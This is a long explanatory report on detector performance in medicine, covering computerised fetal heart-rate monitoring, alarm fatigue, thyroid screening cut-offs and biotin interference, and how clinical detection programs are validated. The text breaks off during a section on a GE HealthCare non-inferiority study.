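The system's sensitivity was 18.2% and its specificity 90.7%. Davis Jones and colleagues conclude from the high specificity that the system does its intended job of identifying healthy fetuses.

High specificity alone doesn't make a pass reassuring. It means that most healthy fetuses pass, but a pass is reassuring only if most fetuses in trouble fail, and here 82% of them passed. A pass multiplies the odds of a bad outcome by (1 − 0.182) / 0.907, or 0.90, a reduction of only a tenth. If 1% of pregnancies end badly, 99.1% of those that pass will end well, compared with 99.0% of all pregnancies. If 30% end badly, the figures are 72.1% and 70.0%.

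A better defence from Davis Jones and colleagues is that some of these fetuses were healthy when staff recorded the trace and developed problems later, for example during labour. Sensitivity was indeed higher in the last 24 hours before birth (23.0%) than in the 24 hours before that (13.2%), but even in the last day more than three-quarters of the bad outcomes followed a pass. Current advice is that a result applies only to the time of the recording, so an earlier pass is not a reason to dismiss a new concern.

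The system looks somewhat better at predicting stillbirth. Bhide, Meroni and colleagues (2023), in *The significance of meeting Dawes–Redman criteria in computerised antenatal fetal heart rate*, studied about 14,000 high-risk pregnancies at a London hospital, using the last trace before each birth. Of the 907 babies whose trace failed the criteria, 12 were stillborn (13.2 per 1,000), compared with 20 of the 13,112 whose trace passed (1.5 per 1,000). A fail is therefore a serious warning, while the stillbirth rate after a pass was about a third below the overall rate of 2.3 per 1,000.

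But 20 of the 32 stillbirths followed a pass. Some were probably unpreventable, since no trace can predict that the placenta will suddenly separate days later, and the median time from a passed trace to birth was four days. Doctors also saw the results and may have prevented some deaths by delivering babies who failed, which would make the system look less sensitive than it is. Bhide and colleagues point out that hiding the results from doctors would avoid this problem but be unethical.

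False alarms are the other concern. Nearly 99% of the babies whose traces failed in London were born alive, and more than half of the failed traces were recorded before 37 weeks, when healthy fetuses often lack the accelerations that the system looks for. Stampalija, Bhide and colleagues (2023), in *Computerized cardiotocography and Dawes-Redman criteria*, warn that a failed trace in a low-risk woman can lead doctors to intervene without evidence that intervening helps.

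Many low-risk women have these traces. Birth Small Talk's *Nonsense-based CTG use* (2026), a blog critical of CTG, describes a study of German insurance records in which 24,679 low-risk women had an average of 4.9 CTGs before labour, although national guidance doesn't recommend any. The caesarean rate was 20.1% among those who had at least one CTG and 3.4% among those who had none. In high-risk women the pattern was reversed, at 33.5% with a CTG and 46.5% without. The traces probably didn't cause most of the difference among low-risk women. Cautious doctors may order more tests and also recommend more caesareans, as the blog suggests.

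A newer program from Oxford has a much higher reported sensitivity. In *Identifying High-Risk Pre-Term Pregnancies Using the Fetal Heart Rate and Machine Learning*, Davis Jones, Cooke and Vatish (2026) trained a random forest on seven features of traces recorded before 37 weeks. It reached a sensitivity of 76.2% and a specificity of 87.5%. However, they compared premature babies who had a bad outcome with babies of near-average birthweight born at term after a trouble-free pregnancy. They left out the cases in between, which doctors find hardest, so the program would probably do worse in a clinic. Even at the published accuracy, only about 6% of its flags would be correct in a population where 1% of pregnancies have a bad outcome.

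### Alarm fatigue

Alarm fatigue is the tendency of staff to respond more slowly, or not at all, when most alarms are false. The INFANT software issued alerts often enough that it could cause this. Women who had any alerts had a median of nine during labour, at a rate of 1.37 an hour. A central screen showing ten such labours would display a new alert about every four and a half minutes. Most alerts were blue, the mildest kind, and more serious ones were much rarer.

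Red alerts were uncommon enough for staff to take seriously, but staff would still have learned from experience that the baby was usually fine. Even if every death and every case of encephalopathy that needed cooling had followed a red alert, there would have been only one such outcome for every 93 women with a red alert, so a midwife could see red alerts for years without seeing either outcome.

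The trial didn't measure alarm fatigue directly, and its indirect evidence is mixed. The median time from the last red alert to birth was 58 minutes whether or not staff could see the alert, so seeing it doesn't seem to have led staff to act faster. Many of the alerts were invalid and needed a change of sensor rather than a birth, so the lack of a difference isn't necessarily a failure. The extra scalp blood tests and the drop in yellow alerts suggest that staff were paying attention.

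Staff can also learn to explain away a real warning. New Zealand's Health and Disability Commissioner considered a complaint from the mother of a boy who was born in poor condition by emergency caesarean and spent more than a month in hospital. She said staff had put abnormal readings down to loss of contact with the sensor and had not responded properly. Loss of contact is common and usually harmless, so staff can easily assume it is the cause and miss a real problem.

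### Relying too much on the software

The opposite risk is that staff trust the software too much when it raises no alarm. Before the INFANT trial, some people worried that midwives would leave women alone more often if a computer was monitoring the trace. The researchers checked this by counting how often staff identified themselves to the bedside system with a thumbprint. The rate was 4.22 times an hour with the software and 4.21 without it. Vaginal examinations were also about equally frequent in the two groups.

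This is good evidence that staff didn't leave the room more often. It can't show how closely they looked at the trace while they were there, or whether anyone ever ignored their own doubts because there was no alert. To find out, researchers would have to look at babies who did badly without a red alert and compare how quickly staff acted with and without the software.

When several people can see a trace on a central screen, each may assume that somebody else is responsible for it. HSSIB found that hospitals often installed these screens without a clear purpose or defined roles for the staff using them. A hospital that adds a detector to a central screen should decide beforehand who responds to a flag, how soon, and who takes over if that person is in the operating theatre.

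Organisations can also rely too much on a program. NHS guidance on preventing stillbirth referred to Dawes-Redman by name, and HSSIB found that some national guidance had led trusts to buy equipment without checking that it suited them. One trust had to run two monitoring systems because the Dawes-Redman software sent its analysis only to its manufacturer's server. HSSIB recommended that the guidance refer to computerised CTG analysis in general rather than to Dawes-Redman. Dawes-Redman had been in use for about three decades before Davis Jones and colleagues published what they describe as the first evaluation of its intended purpose at term.

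### Measuring oxygen instead of guessing at it

Better software can't recover information that the heart rate doesn't contain. Doctors can't always tell from a worrying pattern whether the fetus is short of oxygen, where the problem is or which treatment would help, according to the University of Pittsburgh's *Pitt, UPMC and Magee-Womens Research Institute Join National Effort*.

ARPA-H, a US government agency that funds health research, is paying for new sensors to fill that gap. Its programme, Making Obstetrics Care Smart (MOCS), has a budget of $90.7 million over four years, with up to $34 million in the first. According to Femtech Insider, the programme aims to develop a quick test of the placenta to find high-risk women before labour begins, and a wireless monitor that would estimate the fetus's oxygen level during labour and recommend what to do next.

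The agency chose eight projects in 2026. The biggest award announced by a university, up to $39.3 million, is for OMEGA, which Carnegie Mellon University leads. Gazica, writing for the university, describes a wearable monitor that would combine optical, mechanical and electrical signals to estimate how much oxygen reaches the fetus and how well it is coping. A Columbia University team has up to $5 million for another wearable system, according to Columbia Engineering's *Columbia University to Lead ARPA-H-Funded Effort to Transform Childbirth* (2026). Researchers at UC San Diego are developing a test that would measure markers in a small sample of the mother's blood within 30 minutes.

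These projects address the right weakness, since most valid red alerts in the INFANT trial came from babies who turned out well. A direct measure of oxygen could in principle separate these babies from the few in danger. The INFANT software left treatment decisions entirely to staff, so a monitor that recommended a treatment might also help with the poor decisions that followed once staff had recognized a problem.

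According to Health Data Management's *ARPA-H plans to start combining new fetal monitoring signals in June 2027* (2026), Kate Arnold, the obstetrician who runs MOCS, said in November 2026 that teams would start testing in June 2027 how to combine the new signals into a single result, but she presented no results for patients. The teams still have to establish which signals they can measure reliably in labour and whether staff can interpret the result in time to act on it. Some drop in oxygen is normal during labour, so they also need to find out how low the level can fall, and for how long, before it does harm. If they set that limit too cautiously, the new monitors could cause as many unnecessary caesareans as the old ones.

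## Misses and false alarms in thyroid testing

There is usually time to repeat a doubtful thyroid test, and repeating it corrects many errors, including those caused by chance or by a rise in TSH that lasts only a few weeks. The second result will be wrong in the same way if the cause of the error is still present, such as a damaged pituitary gland or an interfering substance in the blood. In newborns, even a correct second result can come too late.

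### Why newborns can't wait

A baby's brain needs thyroid hormone to develop. Babies with congenital hypothyroidism make too little of it from birth, often because the gland is missing, misplaced or unable to produce the hormone properly. The European consensus guideline by van Trotsenburg, Stoupa and colleagues (2021), in *Congenital Hypothyroidism*, recommends starting levothyroxine no later than two weeks after birth. A 2025 review, *Clinical Insight into Congenital Hypothyroidism Among Children*, puts the loss at two IQ points for each week treatment is delayed. That rate can only hold for the first few months, since a year's delay would otherwise mean a loss of more than 100 points.

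Algeria has no national screening programme for congenital hypothyroidism, so doctors there usually have to recognise it from its symptoms. Djermane, Ouarezki and colleagues (2025), in *The Burden of Congenital Hypothyroidism Without Newborn Screening*, studied 288 affected children at 20 centres. The median age at diagnosis was 1.6 months, and 18% were over a year old. Only 28% started treatment within 30 days. Early diagnosis is difficult partly because only about 5% of affected babies have distinctive signs in the first few days, and the most common early sign, prolonged jaundice, has many other causes.

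Among the 47 children who had an IQ test, the mean score was 86, and 11% scored below 70, the usual cutoff for intellectual disability. Children diagnosed later tended to score lower (a correlation of −0.48). Delay was probably not the only reason for the low scores, because about half of all the children also started on too low a dose. Only one child in six had an IQ test, so the mean may not represent the whole group.

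To screen newborns for congenital hypothyroidism, staff put a few drops of the baby's blood on filter paper and a laboratory measures thyroid-stimulating hormone (TSH). With prompt treatment, children with the condition grow up with roughly normal intelligence, according to the American Academy of Pediatrics report *Congenital Hypothyroidism* (2023). But about 70% of the world's newborns are never screened.

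Screening also misses some babies. In premature babies, TSH may not rise until two to six weeks after birth, so a second sample finds cases the first missed. A second TSH test does not help babies whose fault is in the pituitary, because their TSH is usually normal. Programmes that also measure T4 find up to one such case in 16,000 births, and just over half of these babies have moderate or severe disease. Van Trotsenburg and colleagues recommend adding T4 where a programme can afford it.

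### Lowering the TSH cut-off

From November 2021 to August 2022, the Brazilian state of Minas Gerais tested the effect of lowering its TSH cut-off from 10 to 6 mIU/L. Braga, Antunes and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Lowering TSH Cut-Off on Neonatal Screening for Congenital Hypothyroidism*, followed 162,729 newborns, 123 of whom had congenital hypothyroidism. The old cut-off would have missed 50 of them.

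The table shows how each cut-off would have performed on the first blood sample. It leaves out very premature and unstable babies, whom the programme tests repeatedly whatever their first result. The numbers of babies are calculated from the published percentages.

| Cut-off (mIU/L) | Affected babies flagged, of 109 | Healthy babies recalled | PPV | Recall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70 | 99 | 41% | 0.11% |
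| 9 | 77 | 145 | 35% | 0.14% |
| 8 | 86 | 259 | 25% | 0.22% |
| 7 | 93 | 458 | 17% | 0.35% |
| 6 | 109 | 809 | 12% | 0.57% |

Sensitivity at 6 mIU/L appears perfect because the study counted every baby below that level as healthy. Doctors diagnosed three babies from their symptoms after screening had missed them.

Lowering the cut-off from 10 to 8 finds 16 more affected babies and recalls 160 more healthy ones, or 10 for each extra case. Lowering it again to 6 finds another 23 affected babies but recalls 24 more healthy ones for each extra case. Braga and colleagues considered that too many for a public programme and chose a cut-off of 8 for the first sample and 6 for any later one. The lower second cut-off helps only babies who have already been recalled, so most babies with a first result between 6 and 8 would still go undiagnosed.

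Whether that matters depends on how ill they are. Most of the babies with a first result between 6 and 10 had mild disease, with a median free T4 in the normal range, but about a fifth had low free T4. If the same was true of the 23 babies between 6 and 8, about five of them clearly needed treatment. Recalling 550 healthy babies for a second heel prick to find those five and 18 milder cases seems defensible to prevent brain damage. However, a poor region might save more children by spending the money on something else.

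Nobody knows how much treatment helps milder cases. Van Trotsenburg and colleagues found no randomised trials in babies with a TSH of 6 to 20 mIU/L and normal free T4. They say doctors can either treat at once and retest later, or wait a week or two and test again. One large cohort study linked moderately raised TSH at birth to worse results at school age, while a Belgian study found no link. Treating every doubtful case is not a safe default, because too much levothyroxine may itself harm a child's development.

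Other programmes face a different trade-off. In Guangxi, China, staff recalled 5,909 babies with a TSH between 8 and 10 and confirmed the disease in 321, according to a conference abstract in *Screening Pathways through China, the Asia Pacific Region, the World*. A cut-off of 10 would have spared 17 healthy babies a recall for each case it missed. In Ontario, raising the cut-off from 17 to 20 would have spared only about three, according to figures in *Prediction of congenital hypothyroidism based on initial screening thyroid-stimulating-hormone*. Cut-offs don't transfer well between programmes, partly because TSH surges at birth and then falls, and programmes test at different times. Ontario takes its samples one to three days after birth, while Minas Gerais waits until the third to fifth day.

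### What a recall costs the family

In Minas Gerais, most recalls meant a second heel prick at a local clinic. Braga and colleagues analysed second samples from 793 babies, of whom 736 were healthy and 57 were affected. The second test cleared all but 14 of the healthy babies and missed one of the affected babies. PPV rose from 12% after the first test to 80% after the second.

The second test takes time, however. Babies with a first result below 10 mIU/L had their first specialist appointment at a median age of 25 days, compared with 16 days for those with higher results. Babies at 20 mIU/L or above go straight to an emergency appointment without a second sample, which is sensible because they are most at risk from a delay.

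Parents may suffer more when a false alarm leads directly to a specialist. In 1982, Dutch thyroid screening sent about 1,000 healthy babies to paediatricians, roughly 0.6% of births. Tymstra interviewed 31 of the parents for *False Positive Results in Screening Tests* (1986), and they described great strain that affected their relationship with the child.

*A systematic review of the outcomes of false-positive results on newborn screening* (Rosettenstein, Lain and colleagues, 2021) found that parents were often stressed at first, but that the effects were generally short-lived and that poor communication made them worse. The review found only six studies, all published between 1983 and 1996 and none of high quality, so it gives little reason to reject a lower cut-off on the grounds of parents' distress.

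### A program that reduced Ontario's false alarms

De Furia, Branco and Henderson (2025), in *Enhancing TSH-based congenital hypothyroidism screening using machine learning and resampling algorithms*, tried to reduce false alarms with classifiers that used TSH and dozens of other measurements from the same blood spot. They trained 576 models on data from 616,910 Ontario babies. The best one raised the positive predictive value from 10.5% to 16.8% without missing a known case.

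When a first TSH result is above 14, the Ontario laboratory measures the same dried blood again and refers the baby only if the average is above 17. Parents don't hear about the first result, and the whole process already has a positive predictive value of 38.5%, so the new model would spare fewer families a false alarm than it seems to. It could save the laboratory about 1,250 rounds of repeat measurements over nearly five years, but if it replaced the whole process, it would roughly triple the number of healthy babies sent to a specialist.

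Some of the gain may also come from a higher effective cut-off. The lowest TSH in any affected baby was 15.2, so raising the first cut-off from 14 to 15 would have removed some false alarms without missing a known case. But the other measurements seemed to help too, because the two best models got worse when De Furia and colleagues removed any one of those measurements.

The perfect sensitivity may also be an overestimate, because De Furia and colleagues picked the best of 576 models using the same babies on whom they measured its performance. About 12% of the models' attempts to classify the two hardest cases were wrong. A more reliable test would apply the chosen model, unchanged, to babies born later.

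### Missed disease in adults

Overt hypothyroidism harms adults more slowly than it harms newborns. Patients become tired, cold and constipated, and doctors can easily blame age or depression. Levothyroxine usually relieves these symptoms even after months of delay, although in rare cases severe untreated disease can lead to a fatal coma. When the thyroid itself is failing, TSH is high, so a miss usually happens because nobody ordered the test or the laboratory tested the wrong person's blood. Testing a new sample corrects either mistake, provided the doctor orders it when symptoms persist, even after a normal result.

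Repeated TSH-only tests can miss pituitary disease for years, until someone measures free T4. The patient may also lack cortisol, which the adrenal glands make in response to another pituitary hormone. Giving such a patient levothyroxine alone can cause an adrenal crisis, a dangerous collapse in blood pressure. Van Trotsenburg and colleagues therefore advise doctors to check adrenal function before treating newborns with pituitary disease, and the same precaution applies to adults.

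In pregnancy, there is less time to repeat a test. The fetus depends on the mother's thyroid hormone in the early months, and a three-month wait before retesting would use up a third of the pregnancy. Observational studies link even subclinical hypothyroidism in pregnancy to worse outcomes for mother and baby (Bekkering, Agoritsas and colleagues, 2019, *Thyroid hormones treatment for subclinical hypothyroidism*). Such studies can't prove that the condition causes the harm, but guidelines recommend levothyroxine for some of these women, depending on their TSH and whether they have thyroid antibodies.

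### Raised TSH that returns to normal

Most false alarms in adults are results that show subclinical hypothyroidism. Such a result may be accurate, but it counts as a false alarm if TSH soon returns to normal without treatment or if treatment would not help the patient.

| Source | Starting TSH (mIU/L) | Returned to normal |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term study cited by Bekkering and colleagues | 4–10 | 62% within five years |
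| Screening for the TRUST trial | 4.6–19.99 | 62% (1,645 of 2,647) |
| Mexican hospital patients | Mostly below 10 | 71% (158 of 222) |
| Brazilian discussion of earlier studies | 4–6 | About 40% after five years |

The Mexican figures come from *Progression of Subclinical Hypothyroidism in a Mexican Public Hospital Population*, in which 8% of patients developed overt disease. The lowest figure is from *Serum TSH level stability after 5 years in euthyroid adults*, which also reports that only about 10% of people with a TSH of 4 to 6 develop a TSH above 10 or need treatment within five years.

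Some false alarms in TSH testing occur because the person is recovering from another illness. Others occur because the blood was taken when the person's TSH was near the top of its natural range, so the next result is likely to be lower. A repeat test catches many of these false alarms, which is why guidelines ask for one before treatment.

### The TRUST trial

The TRUST trial, reported in *Thyroid hormone therapy for older adults with subclinical hypothyroidism* (Stott, Rodondi and colleagues, 2017), tested whether levothyroxine helps older people whose TSH stays high. Its 737 participants were aged 65 or over and had normal free T4 and at least two raised TSH results, three months to three years apart. Half, chosen at random, received levothyroxine, and the other half received a placebo. A computer adjusted the levothyroxine dose to bring TSH into the normal range and made sham adjustments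 to the placebo, so neither patients nor doctors knew who was receiving the drug.

After a year, average TSH had fallen from 6.4 to 3.6 with levothyroxine and to 5.5 with placebo. The two main outcomes were scores for hypothyroid symptoms and tiredness. Each ran from 0 to 100, and 9 points was the smallest difference that would matter to a patient. The groups differed by 0.0 points for symptoms (95% confidence interval −2.0 to 2.1) and 0.4 points for tiredness (−2.1 to 2.9). The trial therefore rules out an average benefit large enough to matter to patients on either score.

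The trial by Stott and colleagues provides less evidence about people with severe symptoms or a high TSH. The average symptom score was only about 17 at the start, and 27% of the patients scored zero, which left little room for improvement. Three-quarters had a TSH below 7. The researchers had also planned to make heart disease a main outcome, but they recruited too few people to measure it reliably.

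### The harm of too much levothyroxine

Too much levothyroxine has the same effects as an overactive thyroid. It speeds up the heart and can cause atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that increases the risk of stroke. It also causes bone loss, which raises the risk of fractures, especially in women after the menopause.

TRUST found no clear increase in these problems. *Levothyroxine for the Treatment of Subclinical Hypothyroidism and Cardiovascular Disease* reports that the rate of new atrial fibrillation was 0.80 times as high with levothyroxine as with placebo, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.35 to 1.80. For death, the ratio was 1.91, with an interval of 0.65 to 5.60. Both results are compatible with either a useful reduction or a serious increase.

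The trial's patients were also probably at lower risk than most people who take the drug. Their median dose was only 50 micrograms, a computer kept their TSH in range, and half of them were in the trial for less than 18 months. Other patients may take the drug for decades with less careful checks. An excessive dose usually shows up in regular blood tests as a TSH below the normal range, but someone still has to order the test and reduce the dose.

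### The dispute over whom to treat

Bekkering and colleagues' panel of doctors, patients and methodologists strongly recommended against treating most adults with subclinical hypothyroidism. Several guidelines from medical organisations had recommended treating some of these patients.

| Guidance | TSH above 10 | TSH up to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| American Thyroid Association, 2012 | Consider treatment | Consider treatment if there are symptoms, thyroid antibodies or heart disease |
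| European Thyroid Association, 2013 | Treat under age 70; over 70, consider it if symptoms are clear or heart risk is high | Under 70, try treatment if there are symptoms; over 70, observe |
| Bekkering and colleagues, 2019 | Don't treat up to 20 | Don't treat |

(The panel's advice doesn't apply to women who are trying to become pregnant, and may not apply to people with severe symptoms or to adults under about 30.)

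The case for treating subclinical hypothyroidism is strongest for younger people with a TSH above 10. In observational studies, that level is associated with more coronary disease, heart failure and deaths from heart disease, while levels of 5 to 10 mostly are not. Each year, 2% to 5% of people with the condition progress to overt disease, which at a constant rate would be 18% to 40% over ten years. A higher TSH increases the risk. TRUST included few people with a TSH above 10 and nobody under 65, so supporters of treatment can reasonably argue that it doesn't settle the question for these patients.

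The panel relied on 21 trials with 2,192 participants, which found no important improvement in quality of life, tiredness, depression or other symptoms. When it excluded TRUST to see whether younger people did better, it still found no benefit, though the evidence was weaker for some outcomes. Symptoms are a poor reason to treat, because 20% to 25% of people with a normal TSH also report one or two of them. A trial of levothyroxine in a single patient can't easily separate the drug's effect from a placebo effect, and most people who start the drug stay on it for years.

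The panel has much stronger evidence than the other side for older people with a TSH below 10. For a 45-year-old with a TSH of 15, neither side has a large trial, and the evidence doesn't support a conclusion as strong as "don't treat". But about 90% of people with subclinical hypothyroidism have a TSH below 10, so the unresolved part of the dispute concerns a minority of patients.

### From 10,000 tests to treatments started

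Bekkering and colleagues report that 4% to 20% of adults have subclinical hypothyroidism, depending mainly on the cut-off and the population. If 10% of 10,000 tested adults had it, a detector that flags raised TSH would flag those 1,000, about 900 with a TSH up to 10 and 100 with a TSH above 10.

If 62% of the 900 return to normal on repeat testing, 558 are cleared and 342 still have a raised TSH. Adding the 100 people with a higher TSH gives 442 with a persistently raised TSH. This total assumes that all 100 stay above 10, though probably fewer would.

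How many people start treatment depends on their doctors' decisions. Bekkering and colleagues cite a British study in which a third of adults were offered treatment after a single test. They also report that about a third of people with subclinical hypothyroidism have no symptoms, so about 228 of the 342 would have symptoms.

| Policy | Treatments started | TSH would have returned to normal anyway |
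|---|---|---|
| Treat a third after one test; retest the others and treat those still above 10 | 400 | 186 |
| Retest everyone; treat those above 10 and those with symptoms | 328 | 0 |
| Retest everyone; treat only those above 10 | 100 | 0 |

In the first row, doctors immediately treat 333 people, of whom 300 have a TSH up to 10. Without treatment, 186 of those 300 would have returned to normal. The second test avoids treating those 186, but doctors can't tell from it whether the remaining patients will benefit. Under the panel's rule, almost none of the 1,000 would start levothyroxine.

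The 62% is a long-term figure, so a single repeat test after three months would probably clear fewer people. Doctors are likely to choose people with higher results for immediate treatment, so fewer than 186 might have recovered without treatment. All the numbers rise or fall with the share flagged. If 4% of adults had a raised TSH instead of 10%, the first policy would start 160 treatments and the last would start 40.

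Leaving mild cases untreated also carries a risk. If 2% to 5% of the 342 progress each year, 7 to 17 of them will develop overt hypothyroidism in the first year. An annual blood test would find most of them early, and it is a reasonable burden if it spares the others a daily tablet.

### False results that led to treatment

Biotin supplements can make a healthy person's results look like Graves' disease, in which antibodies overstimulate the thyroid. *Biotin induced biochemical hyperthyroidism* (James, Stalan and Kuzhively, 2023) describes a 64-year-old man with multiple sclerosis. His TSH was low and his thyroid hormones were high, but his only symptoms were fatigue and a fast heartbeat at the first visit. His doctors started him on drugs that suppress the thyroid. Two months later his results hadn't changed, and the doctors discovered he was taking 10 milligrams of biotin a day.

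Repeating the test didn't correct the error, because the patient was still taking biotin. The error was discovered because the antithyroid drugs appeared to have no effect. It was potentially dangerous, since the drugs could have made him hypothyroid while biotin kept his TSH reading falsely low.

Biotin can also cause a false positive on the test for the antibodies that cause Graves' disease, according to *Pseudo-endocrine Disorders*, a 2024 review. A doctor who ordered this test to confirm the diagnosis could therefore become more confident in a wrong one.

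Doctors can avoid the mistake by asking about supplements. *Effect of High-dose Biotin on Thyroid Function Tests* (Ardabilygazir, Afshariyamchlou and colleagues, 2018) describes another patient with multiple sclerosis whose results suggested Graves' disease, despite no symptoms and a normal physical examination. The doctors attributed the results to biotin. *How Biotin Induces Misleading Results in Thyroid Bioassays* (Odhaib, Mansour and Haddad, 2019) reports four cases in which patients taking 20 to 30 milligrams of biotin had normal results again within 24 to 48 hours of stopping. A repeat test therefore works well if the patient stops biotin first.

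Antibodies are harder to deal with because the patient can't stop making them. Some of the Kobe patients with macro-TSH were already taking levothyroxine. Repeating the test on the same machine would show the same high TSH, and a doctor who kept increasing the dose to bring it down could give the patient far too much hormone.

In November 2017, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reported a rise in harmful incidents linked to biotin interference with laboratory tests, including one death, and warned that the errors may go undetected (*Biotin (vitamin B7)*, 2017). The death followed a falsely low result on a test for troponin, a marker of heart attacks, not on a thyroid test. The FDA urged doctors to ask patients whether they take biotin and, if so, to tell the laboratory, according to the American Hospital Association (2017). In a 2019 update, summarised by the University of Utah, the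 agency asked manufacturers to find the lowest concentration of biotin that could distort their tests.

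## Testing a detector before clinical use

The FDA learned from reports about patients how harmful biotin interference could be, because laboratories were already using the affected tests. Developers of a detector can find many errors sooner by testing it in stages, each closer to real care than the last.

| Stage | Errors it can catch | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen patients from the same archive | Memorised patients, settings that worked by luck | Whether the program works elsewhere |
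| Patients at other hospitals | Dependence on one hospital's machines, staff or patients | Whether live data arrive complete and on time |
| Silent running, with live scores hidden from staff | Missing or late data, far more flags than expected | How staff respond to a flag |
| Supervised use | Confusing displays, flags that staff ignore or misread | Whether patients do better |
| Randomised trial | Lack of benefit, harm from extra intervention | Very rare harms, effects of later versions |

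The later stages cost more and carry more risk for patients, so a program that fails on an archive shouldn't reach a ward.

### Patients the program hasn't seen

The program in Silva and colleagues' study may simply have recognised babies it had trained on. To avoid this, developers put all of a patient's windows in either the training data or the test data.

In *Automated interpretation of cardiotocography using deep learning in a nationwide multicenter study*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2025) cut traces from South Korean hospitals into five-minute pieces. A trace could last 70 minutes, so one delivery could supply 14 pieces. The researchers divided the data by delivery, which kept those pieces in the same set.

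The same rule applies to thyroid patients with several blood tests. It also applies to every choice developers make from data, because a threshold chosen by looking at the test patients will seem better than it is.

Even unseen patients are an easy test if they come from the same archive as the training cases. *Differential Diagnosis of Thyrotoxicosis by Machine Learning Models with Laboratory Findings* compares seven algorithms on a randomly held-out 30% of its patients. This can show that a program has memorised its training cases, but not that it would fail with another laboratory's assay.

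### Other hospitals

Park and colleagues built their network with data from 11 hospitals and tested it at three others. Its AUROC was 0.88 on unseen deliveries from the original hospitals and 0.86, 0.90 and 0.86 at the new ones, so its performance doesn't seem to depend on one hospital's machines or patients.

However, the labels were obstetricians' readings of the traces, not the babies' condition. The performance of the network that predicted cord blood pH, by a different Park, fell from 0.89 to 0.72 on outside data, possibly because a late deceleration looks much the same everywhere, but its link with acidaemia depends on how quickly the local staff deliver the baby.

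The selection of cases can affect a detector's score as much as the hospital does. In *DeepCTG® 1.0*, Ben M'Barek, Jauvion and colleagues (2023) describe a simple program that predicts acidaemia from four features of the last usable 30 minutes of trace. They tested it on each of three data sets after training it on the other two. Its AUROC was 0.74 on the CTU-UHB recordings and on births at a hospital near Paris, but between 0.77 and 0.87 on a set from Lyon, Brno and Oxford. That set contains only babies with a pH below 7.05 or between 7.25 and 7.30, so it leaves out the doubtful cases in between.

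*A machine learning-assisted system to predict thyrotoxicosis* shows the same effect in a program that uses heart-rate data to find people with high free T4. The program detected 87 of 101 cases and gave 79 false alarms, 74 of them in people with subclinical disease. Excluding everyone with subclinical disease raised its positive predictive value from 52% to 95%. A clinic can't exclude those people, so 52% is the relevant figure. The safest test includes every eligible patient in a given period.

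### The 2025 comparison with clinicians

Miyata, Shibata and colleagues (2025) show in *Cardiotocography-Based Experimental Comparison of Artificial Intelligence and Human Judgment* how badly a program can perform on new births. They trained two programs on 3,519 traces recorded at six Japanese hospitals and clinics between 2013 and 2017. One was a random forest that used 44 features of the trace, and the other was a deep neural network that processed the trace as an image. Both were trained to predict asphyxia, defined as an Apgar score below 6 or a cord pH below 7.1.

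The test used births at Fukuoka University Hospital between 2018 and 2020. On a website, 34 obstetricians and 22 midwives judged the same traces, about four people to each trace. The full comparison covered 489 births, 31 of them with asphyxia.

| Method | Affected babies found, of 31 | False alarms, of 458 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 7 | 37 | 0.69 |
| Deep network | 7 | 83 | 0.52 |
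| Random forest | 1 | 28 | 0.51 |
| Clinicians' and deep network's scores added | 4 | 24 | 0.64 |

The clinicians did best, but they missed 24 of the 31 babies. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for their sensitivity is wide, from about 11% to 40%.

The deep network's result was close to guessing. Miyata and colleagues report that it had reached an AUROC of 0.949 in cross-validation, in which developers split their data into parts and test on each part after training on the others. Their introduction gives an earlier figure of 0.7, so the fall may be smaller than it looks. They couldn't explain the difference. Perhaps the sickest babies in the training data came mostly from certain hospitals, and the network learned to recognise those hospitals' recordings, which wouldn't help in a test at a single hospital. Testing the network separately on each training hospital would have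 shown whether this was the problem.

Miyata and colleagues argue that the network could complement human judgment, because it found three babies that the clinicians missed. They also write that combining the two improved sensitivity, but in their results the number of affected babies detected fell from seven to four. Flagging a trace whenever either the clinicians or the network did would have found ten babies, but it would also have raised between 83 and 120 false alarms. The experiment is good evidence against using this network, but 31 affected babies are too few to measure what it might add.

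### How many patients a test needs

Suppose a detector misses a share *m* of affected babies. The chance that it misses none of the *n* affected babies in a test is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the miss rate is the value of *m* that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *m*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *m*) ≈ −3. For small *m*, ln(1 − *m*) is close to −*m*, so

*m* ≈ 3/*n*

If a program had found all 31 affected babies in the Fukuoka test, its true miss rate could still have been almost 10%. A program would have to find all of 300 affected babies to show a miss rate below 1%. At the 0.7% rate of poor outcomes in the INFANT trial, a test with 300 affected babies would need about 43,000 births (300 / 0.007), nearly as many as in the whole trial.

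| Condition | Frequency | People needed to include 300 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Poor outcome of labour | 0.7% | 43,000 |
| Neonatal encephalopathy | 2 in 1,000 | 150,000 |
| Congenital hypothyroidism | 1 in 3,000 | 900,000 |
| Congenital hypothyroidism from pituitary disease | 1 in 16,000 | 4.8 million |

If the detector misses one affected baby, the requirement rises from 300 affected babies to about 474, or 68,000 births. No CTG detector is close to a 1% miss rate, but measuring even a mediocre one takes a large sample. Estimating a sensitivity of about 80% to within five percentage points takes 1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.05², or 246, affected babies.

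Few hospitals can supply such numbers alone. The INFANT Centre's *AI4LIFE* page describes an Irish project to predict encephalopathy caused by oxygen shortage that uses records from one Cork hospital between 2019 and 2025. To include 300 babies with encephalopathy over those seven years, a hospital would need more than 21,000 births a year.

Developers can save effort by collecting records of affected babies from many archives and adding a sample of records from healthy babies. They can then measure sensitivity and specificity separately and combine them with the true prevalence to calculate positive predictive value (PPV). This works only if the collected cases are typical, and an archive of lawsuits or inquiries would probably contain too many obvious cases.

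Repeating a test on the same cases doesn't increase the number of cases. Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad describe a robot that sorted the same 1,000 blood tubes five times, with 99.98% accuracy over the 5,000 results. The repeats show that the robot is consistent, but the sample is still 1,000 tubes. The researchers had also planted the errors it had to find, so the result doesn't show how it would handle errors that occur in ordinary work.

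### GE HealthCare's comparison with nurses

Pardasani, Vitullo and colleagues (2026), in *Non‐inferiority analysis of a fetal heart rate artificial intelligence algorithm*, tested whether a GE HealthCare program labels traces about as well as nurses do. In a non-inferiority study, researchers set a margin beforehand and check whether the new method is worse than the old one by more than that margin.

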